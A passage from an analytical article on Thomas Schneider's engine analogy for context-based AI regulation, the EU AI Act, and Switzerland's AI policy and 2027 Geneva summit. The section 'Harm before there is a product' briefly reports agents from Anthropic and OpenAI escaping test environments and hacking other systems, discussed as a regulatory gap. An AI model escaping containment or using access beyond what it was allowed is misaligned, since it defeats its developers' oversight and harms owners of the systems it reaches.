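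| Protection of those affected | Patients can get a second opinion | Applicants can get reasons and a human review | Users can complain and delete their data |

Most of the table supports Schneider. A test for bias against women applicants would not show whether a diagnosis is sound. A rule requiring all users to have professional training would make sense in a hospital but be absurd for a chatbot.

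The component row is different. If the model often misreads dates, the hospital tool may confuse old and new test results, and the hiring filter may miscount years of experience. Each customer can add checks, but only the developer can correct the model itself, and it would be wasteful for every customer to discover the same fault separately.

The chatbot also fits the scheme poorly because it has no fixed context. A user may ask about chest pain and a minute later want help with a job application. Schneider's phrase "the function of the engine" suggests that medical rules should apply whenever the chatbot in effect gives medical advice. This is reasonable in principle but hard to enforce, since the company cannot know in advance what people will ask.

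### Aircraft and cars

Some rules for engines are more international than others. Schneider said at EuroDIG that pilots can land anywhere in the world using much the same procedures, whereas the British drive on the left and the Germans keep some roads without a speed limit. He does not regard these differences in driving rules as a failure, since British drivers can still take their cars to the continent. The two systems are interoperable, meaning they work together without being the same.

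He has given two explanations for the contrast. In New Delhi he said that aviation is global while people use cars locally. At the 2024 IGF he attributed it to trust. He said passengers accept rules written by international experts because they cannot fly the plane themselves, but the closer a decision comes to people's own lives, the more they want to make it themselves. He mentioned a river in Liverpool with fences and danger signs to keep swimmers out, and said the Swiss would refuse to obey such a ban. He expects patients to welcome strict common standards for AI in heart surgery, but thinks people may not want experts or governments to decide which political or cultural content is right.

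These explanations can lead to different conclusions. A chatbot crosses borders even more easily than an aircraft, which is a reason for common rules, but much of its output is speech, which is a reason for local ones. Schneider acknowledged part of this problem at EuroDIG, saying that AI will probably need more harmonisation than engines did because it is so easy to copy and move. He did not say who should decide how to regulate a product that is both global and politically sensitive.

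### Rules for models

Speakers who shared panels with Schneider have responded to his general argument more than to his comparison of AI with engines. Some broadly agree with him, such as Francesca Rossi of IBM, who favoured oversight tailored to each use when she spoke in Kyoto, according to a machine-written summary in Digital Watch's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023). At EuroDIG, Vanja Skoric of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law accepted his point about complexity but was firmer about the limits. When a youth delegate asked whether governments should ban AI surveillance at borders, Schneider said each context needed its own regime, while Skoric said nobody should use a system that breaches human rights.

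Noura Alhaknani, who works in university information technology, raised the most useful challenge at the 2024 IGF. She compared AI to a cake. A baker can remove an ingredient before mixing but not after baking, so she argued that regulation has to start early, with the data. She also wanted separate rules for each sector and saw no conflict between that and early regulation.

On the same panel, Melinda Claybaugh of Meta said her company tests its Llama model and then lets anyone download it, after which "we have no idea how it's used". She argued that whoever builds a product should deal with its risks. This is sensible, but it makes the tests before release more important, because Meta cannot recall every copy if a dangerous fault appears later.

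The remaining objections come from engine law and AI law rather than from a published critique of Schneider. Aviation authorities certify a new type of aircraft engine separately from the aircraft. The EU also sets emission limits that manufacturers of engines for diggers, generators and lawnmowers must meet. By analogy, a government could require the developer of a general-purpose model to test it before anyone builds it into a product.

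Schneider can accept this without giving up his argument, since he wrote in New Delhi that norms regulate engines too. He could add that even these rules depend on context, because authorities do not hold a lawnmower engine to the standards for an airliner engine. But manufacturers usually know what kind of machine an engine is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not. That makes it harder to choose the right standard for the model and allows a fault to spread much further. The comparison therefore supports some requirements for models but does not settle how strict they should be.

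### The contrast with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it applies across the economy, unlike sectoral laws for single fields such as medicine or transport. It still regulates mostly by use, although Schneider's remark that there is no engine law can sound like a criticism of it. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and leaves most other systems largely alone. The same law also regulates AI models as components, through separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These developers must, for example, document the model and inform the companies that build on it, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

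Schneider's best reply is that he has never ruled out horizontal rules. At EuroDIG he allowed for "some horizontal shared understanding" and perhaps common norms for assessing risk in all sectors. He also said that the EU regulated AI in the only way it could, because the European Commission can regulate markets but not national security, while Britain and the US have different legal traditions. In his interview with SATW he described the Swiss approach as a middle way, with sector-specific changes where possible and general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. He thus disagrees with the EU about how much to put in the general law.

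Schneider also finds it too simple to sort uses into high and low risk, because the kind of risk matters as well as its size, and uses can differ even within healthcare. He prefers the "graduated and differentiated" approach of the Council of Europe treaty. In December 2024 he noted that the EU had asked standards bodies about two years earlier for technical norms to put the Act into practice, and that lawyers and engineers were still struggling to understand each other. Paloma Villa Mateos of the telecoms company Telefónica, who was also on the panel, similarly complained that the Act's definition of high risk was difficult to apply in practice. So a general law still requires many detailed norms, as Schneider would expect, but it gives the work of writing them a common legal basis and a deadline, which a collection of separate rules may lack.

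### Harm before there is a product

Rules based on use have a gap when a system causes harm before anyone uses it for its intended purpose. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg. The agents were still in testing, so there was no hospital, employer or other customer whose sector's rules could have applied.

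The AI Act may have a similar gap. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could perhaps argue that an agent with access to outside systems was being tested in those conditions. The companies could answer that they never intended a real-world test.

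Schneider did not discuss such cases in New Delhi, but he included requirements and liability for the people who "develop, handle and steer" machines. He could also say that a laboratory is a context. Factories have to follow safety rules when they test engines that nobody has bought yet. Similarly, a company that releases an agent onto other people's computers could be liable regardless of what it meant to sell.

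This is a fair reply, but it stretches the idea of regulating AI by its use to include building and testing AI. The difference he described in Luxembourg also weakens it. An engine that explodes on a test bench damages what is nearby, while software with an internet connection can reach computers anywhere. Rules for AI laboratories would therefore have to be stricter about containment than the comparison with engines suggests.

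### Two hundred years of adaptation

In New Delhi, Schneider said that governments are still adapting their rules for machines with engines after 200 years. He meant this as reassurance that nobody has to get everything right at once, but people can be harmed while the rules develop. The first law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, in the Australian state of Victoria, dates from 1970, more than 80 years after the first petrol cars.

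Schneider's complaint to SATW about slow lawmaking shows that he does not think AI allows for such delays. His comparison with engines is compatible with this complaint if the comparison describes how societies handled engines and the complaint explains why they must handle AI faster. Governments also have a head start with AI, because laws on discrimination, medical products and liability already exist. But the more he stresses the need for speed, the less the history of engines can show that his approach will succeed, because societies made those corrections slowly and after accidents.

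His remedy is to change how democracies make rules. He argues that parliaments still reflect the political groups that industrialisation produced, such as employers, workers, farmers and Christian conservatives. He calls for new forms of representation because he thinks these groups no longer match how people live. At EuroDIG he recalled that Italy and Germany did not exist when the first railways spread across Europe, and that nation states and parliaments with working-class parties followed within decades. (In the automatic transcript he also says France did not exist, which is wrong.) He expects AI to change government just as deeply over the next 20 to 50 years.

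He wants lawmakers to adapt rules continuously with the help of AI instead of spending five years on each law. He has not explained who would approve the faster changes, how voters could reverse them, or what the AI would do. These details also matter for his argument about engines, because a parliament would find it harder to keep thousands of separate rules up to date than one.

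## Context-based regulation in Swiss policy

Switzerland was already dealing with AI mainly through existing law, field by field, before Schneider compared AI with engines. In 2018 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, set up a working group on AI. Schneider represented OFCOM in it, alongside officials from defence, finance, statistics and foreign affairs, according to the member list in *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), a report by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SBFI). The group concluded that general Swiss law was in principle sufficient for AI, but that some areas of application needed work.

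That is close to Schneider's later argument. It came four years before his first recorded use of the engine comparison, so he was probably using the comparison to explain an approach Switzerland already had. He may have helped to shape that approach in the working group, but the group had at least a dozen members and an SBFI official chaired it. The Federal Council's preference for technology-neutral law is not specific to AI, since it had set out similar principles in a 2018 report on blockchain.

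### The options in OFCOM's overview

ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act led Switzerland to reconsider AI regulation. In November 2023 the Federal Council asked OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe Division to set out how the country could regulate AI. They led a coordination group of about 25 federal agencies, compared the rules in 20 countries, and heard from companies, academics and civil society. OFCOM's resulting *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) describes AI's opportunities and risks as "heavily dependent on the context of use", which is also Schneider's main point.

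The overview has three approaches, each going further than the one before, and the second comes in two versions.

| Approach | What it would add | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue sector by sector | Only the changes that individual agencies find necessary; no ratification of the AI Convention | Tackles problems where they arise, at the lowest cost | Leaves gaps and contradictions on problems that all sectors share |
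| Ratify the AI Convention, minimum version | New duties mainly for public bodies, with lighter ones for some companies | Meets the treaty's requirements without new institutions | Protects only the bare essentials |
| Ratify the AI Convention, more extensive version | Similarly extensive duties for public bodies and companies | Protects fundamental rights more fully | Places more requirements on business |
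| Ratify it and follow the AI Act | Risk classes and detailed product rules like the EU's | Could make it easier to sell in the EU | Brings dense regulation, and easier access depends on a separate deal with the EU |

The two middle versions would treat loan applications differently. Swiss data protection law already requires a bank to tell a customer when software alone has rejected a loan. The minimum version could extend this duty to cases where an employee makes the decision with the software's help. It could also require the state to list its own AI systems in a public register. The more extensive version might require the bank to register its system too and have an authority confirm its risk assessment. It might also let supervisors impose penalties, whereas under the minimum version they might only be able to investigate.

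OFCOM's separate analysis of the sectors is evidence against continuing to regulate AI only sector by sector, an approach Schneider has never advocated. OFCOM found that the sectors face similar difficulties with AI: opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination. Sectors weigh these differently, which supports Schneider's emphasis on context. But if every agency writes its own transparency rule, a company working in several fields may have to follow several incompatible ones. Federal agencies told OFCOM that they wanted common solutions to shared problems.

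Switzerland and the EU have an agreement to recognise each other's product tests, and the AI Act affects 12 of the 20 product sectors the agreement covers. If Switzerland followed the Act, Swiss firms would have to meet EU-style rules at home without getting easier access to the EU market, unless the EU agreed to extend the agreement to AI. OFCOM expected such an extension in 2028 at the earliest. Using EU estimates, it put the cost of complying at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk systems, plus another 2–5% for checking that they comply. Companies already selling in the EU would probably pay nothing extra, since they have to follow the Act anyway.

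### The Federal Council's choice

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose the middle approach. According to OFCOM's web page on the decision, *Artificial Intelligence*, Switzerland will bring the AI Convention into its own law. Any legislative changes this requires should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as industry agreements, will supplement the law.

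This matches Schneider's argument well, including on institutions. He doubts that AI needs one authority, and OFCOM's minimum version would rely as far as possible on existing regulators, such as those for financial markets, data protection and telecommunications. However, the overview also calls for federal agencies to coordinate once Switzerland ratifies the treaty, whereas the norms for engines that Schneider describes developed without such coordination.

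The published decision does not specify whether the government will choose the minimum or the more extensive version. So far the plans look closer to the minimum, because they concentrate on the public sector. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), likewise describes the treaty as applying primarily to state bodies. The government's proposals on discrimination will be a better test. The Swiss constitution already forbids public bodies to discriminate, but OFCOM acknowledged that the law has only scattered rules against discrimination by private companies. If the draft does not fill those gaps, the government will in effect have chosen the minimum on this point.

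### The October 2026 documents and the delay

The Federal Council originally wanted a draft of the binding rules ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, along with a plan for the non-binding measures. On 28 October 2026 it took note of OFCOM's first results and the state of the work, as Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported. OFCOM published two documents.

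One is a report on sectoral measures, based on a survey of all federal agencies. It summarizes what they are doing or planning to do about AI in their own fields, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The report is useful for context-based regulation because a government that relies on many separate rules needs to know where they overlap and what they miss.

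The other document is a guide to writing an AI code. OFCOM intends it as a toolbox to help companies and trade associations develop their own voluntary measures. The government also lists industry dialogues, guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments among its non-binding measures. These resemble the technical and social norms in Schneider's account of engines, but a company can ignore a voluntary code more easily than a driver can ignore a speed limit. OFCOM concluded in the overview that self-regulation alone would not meet the treaty's aims in the private sector.

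The binding rules are late, and Swiss IT Magazine reported that the consultation is now due in spring 2027, under the Federal Office of Justice. Cantons, political parties, associations and anyone else interested can then comment on a draft before the government sends a bill to parliament. Ratification also needs parliament's approval, and opponents can force a popular vote if they collect enough signatures. Federal elections are due in October 2027, so a newly elected parliament will probably decide, and binding rules are unlikely before 2028.

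Until then, Switzerland cannot help bring the treaty into force, although a Swiss ambassador chaired the negotiations. The delay also supports Schneider's complaint that lawmaking is slow. Each sector-specific change may be simpler on its own, but the Office of Justice still has to work out which common rules the changes need.

### Schneider's account of the plan

In his 2026 interview with SATW, Schneider said the draft would focus on the public sector. Companies would face specific binding duties where fundamental rights require them, for example on transparency. He still expected the draft by the end of 2026. That timing is now out of date, but his description of the content may still be accurate.

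The interviewer told Schneider that many Swiss companies see regulation as a brake. He replied that markets need some rules to function, investors need stable conditions, and consumers need to trust that someone will limit the damage. He said the state should create the right incentives by "the simplest and least bureaucratic means possible". This is a reasonable argument for having some rules, but it does not show how many are needed. A critic of the Swiss plan could use it to argue for stricter rules, on the grounds that patients or job applicants will not trust a system whose maker merely promises to behave well.

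Public trust is also one of the Federal Council's three official objectives for AI regulation, along with innovation and fundamental rights. These objectives can conflict. For example, a public register of private AI systems might increase trust and protect applicants from discrimination, but would also create work for small companies. Schneider's phrase about simple means is a reason to choose the lighter of two measures that work equally well, but it does not help much when the lighter one works less well.

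### Business support and civil society criticism

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision and called for an "EU-compatible" Swiss approach. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, it described the use of industry agreements alongside legislation as far-sighted, since it already considered existing law largely sufficient for AI. It quoted OFCOM's statement that Switzerland's technology-neutral law offers a stable foundation in principle. The quotation is accurate but one-sided, since OFCOM also found that all its background studies showed a need for action.

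A year later, the federation economiesuisse warned against hasty measures that could stifle AI's development. Its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) recommended rules based on principles and coordinated with existing law. The federation also wanted to secure public trust in AI, so its aims overlap with Schneider's, although he sees more need for new binding law.

In 2024 a broad coalition of civil society groups appealed to the Federal Council for more protection against discrimination by AI. AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group that had opposed exempting companies from the treaty, published the appeal, and OFCOM cited it in the overview as one of a growing number of calls to clarify the law. The coalition's concern fits the legal gap that OFCOM found. If a hiring program wrongly ranks women lower, a voluntary code may persuade the employer to fix it, but a rejected applicant needs a legal right to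 challenge the result.

The government's plan has also been criticized for its timing. When it was announced, Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* described it as promoting business while leaving protective rules for later. That description still fits, because the government has since published the guide to voluntary codes but postponed the consultation on binding rules. The government could fairly answer that existing laws on data protection and discrimination by public bodies apply in the meantime.

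### "Minimal" international rules

On 8 July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, said in Geneva that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The German-language *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes this position as support for international regulation in the leanest possible framework.

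Rösti and Schneider both favour some international rules and as little bureaucracy as possible, but their emphasis differs. Rösti's word "minimal" refers to the amount of regulation, whereas Schneider's comparison with engines is mostly about fitting rules to each use. Engines are subject to thousands of norms, which add up to a lot of regulation even if each is narrow. Rösti was also talking about international governance, and a government can want few global rules while writing more detailed ones at home. Schneider told SATW that a small, open country depends on a world order based on values and rules, and that Switzerland must find new arguments for why everyone is better off keeping to them. That sounds more favourable to international rules than Rösti's remark, though the two positions are compatible.

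### Shared wording and who decides

Schneider sometimes uses almost the same words as the government. When he described the Swiss middle way to SATW, he closely followed the Federal Council's decision from the year before. An ambassador would repeat official policy whether or not he wrote it, so the similarity does not show that Schneider did.

Schneider may still have influenced it earlier, when OFCOM was preparing the overview. OFCOM provided the secretariat, and he would have been an obvious person to consult because of his long experience with the treaty. But the core team also included the Federal Office of Justice and two parts of the foreign ministry. Similar wording could come from any of them, or from the older Swiss practice of writing technology-neutral law. A draft showing that the government changed its position after Schneider proposed something would be stronger evidence.

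Most of the formal powers lie outside OFCOM. The Federal Council chooses the policy, and the justice ministry leads the drafting of binding rules, together with Rösti's ministry and the foreign ministry. The foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law deals with international AI regulation and works with OFCOM and the Office of Justice on applying it in Swiss law, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*. The Chancellery itself sets requirements for the federal administration's use of AI. OFCOM has the most direct control over the non-binding measures, so Schneider's office probably has more influence on the voluntary codes than on the law.

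### The 2027 Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti leads the preparations, and Schneider has presented the plans in New Delhi and in Switzerland. He told SATW that Switzerland wants to contribute to international AI governance, strengthen Geneva as a centre for cooperation, and show itself as an innovative place for research and business. It also hopes to help people in Switzerland deal with AI. Schneider added that AI should improve the lives of as many people as possible without harming the environment.

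These aims are broad enough that the summit could meet most of them without producing any new rules. Schneider said that Switzerland wants "concrete and sustainable results" and already has concrete ideas, but he did not say what they are. He explained that a small country cannot impose solutions, so the government will concentrate on topics where it sees a chance of the broadest possible consensus. The summit will also be a chance to present the Swiss approach to regulation.

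Some members of parliament want something more ambitious. In October 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that members of the National Council, the larger chamber, from all parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (Inside IT, 2026) reported the same month that thirty members of both chambers had formed a parliamentary group on AI ahead of the summit and the consultation on Swiss law.

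Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion that would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control serious risks from especially capable AI. By 13 November the Federal Council had opposed the motion, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The motion would still bind the government if both chambers passed it.

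The proposal concerns dangers that come from the model itself, which context-based regulation handles least well. Schneider's approach allows rules on models, and he has already chaired the negotiation of one binding AI treaty. But a second treaty would be hard to reconcile with Rösti's wish for minimal governance, and it would probably not easily meet Schneider's own criterion of broad consensus by June 2027. The motion is only for starting negotiations, which would be easier than finishing them.
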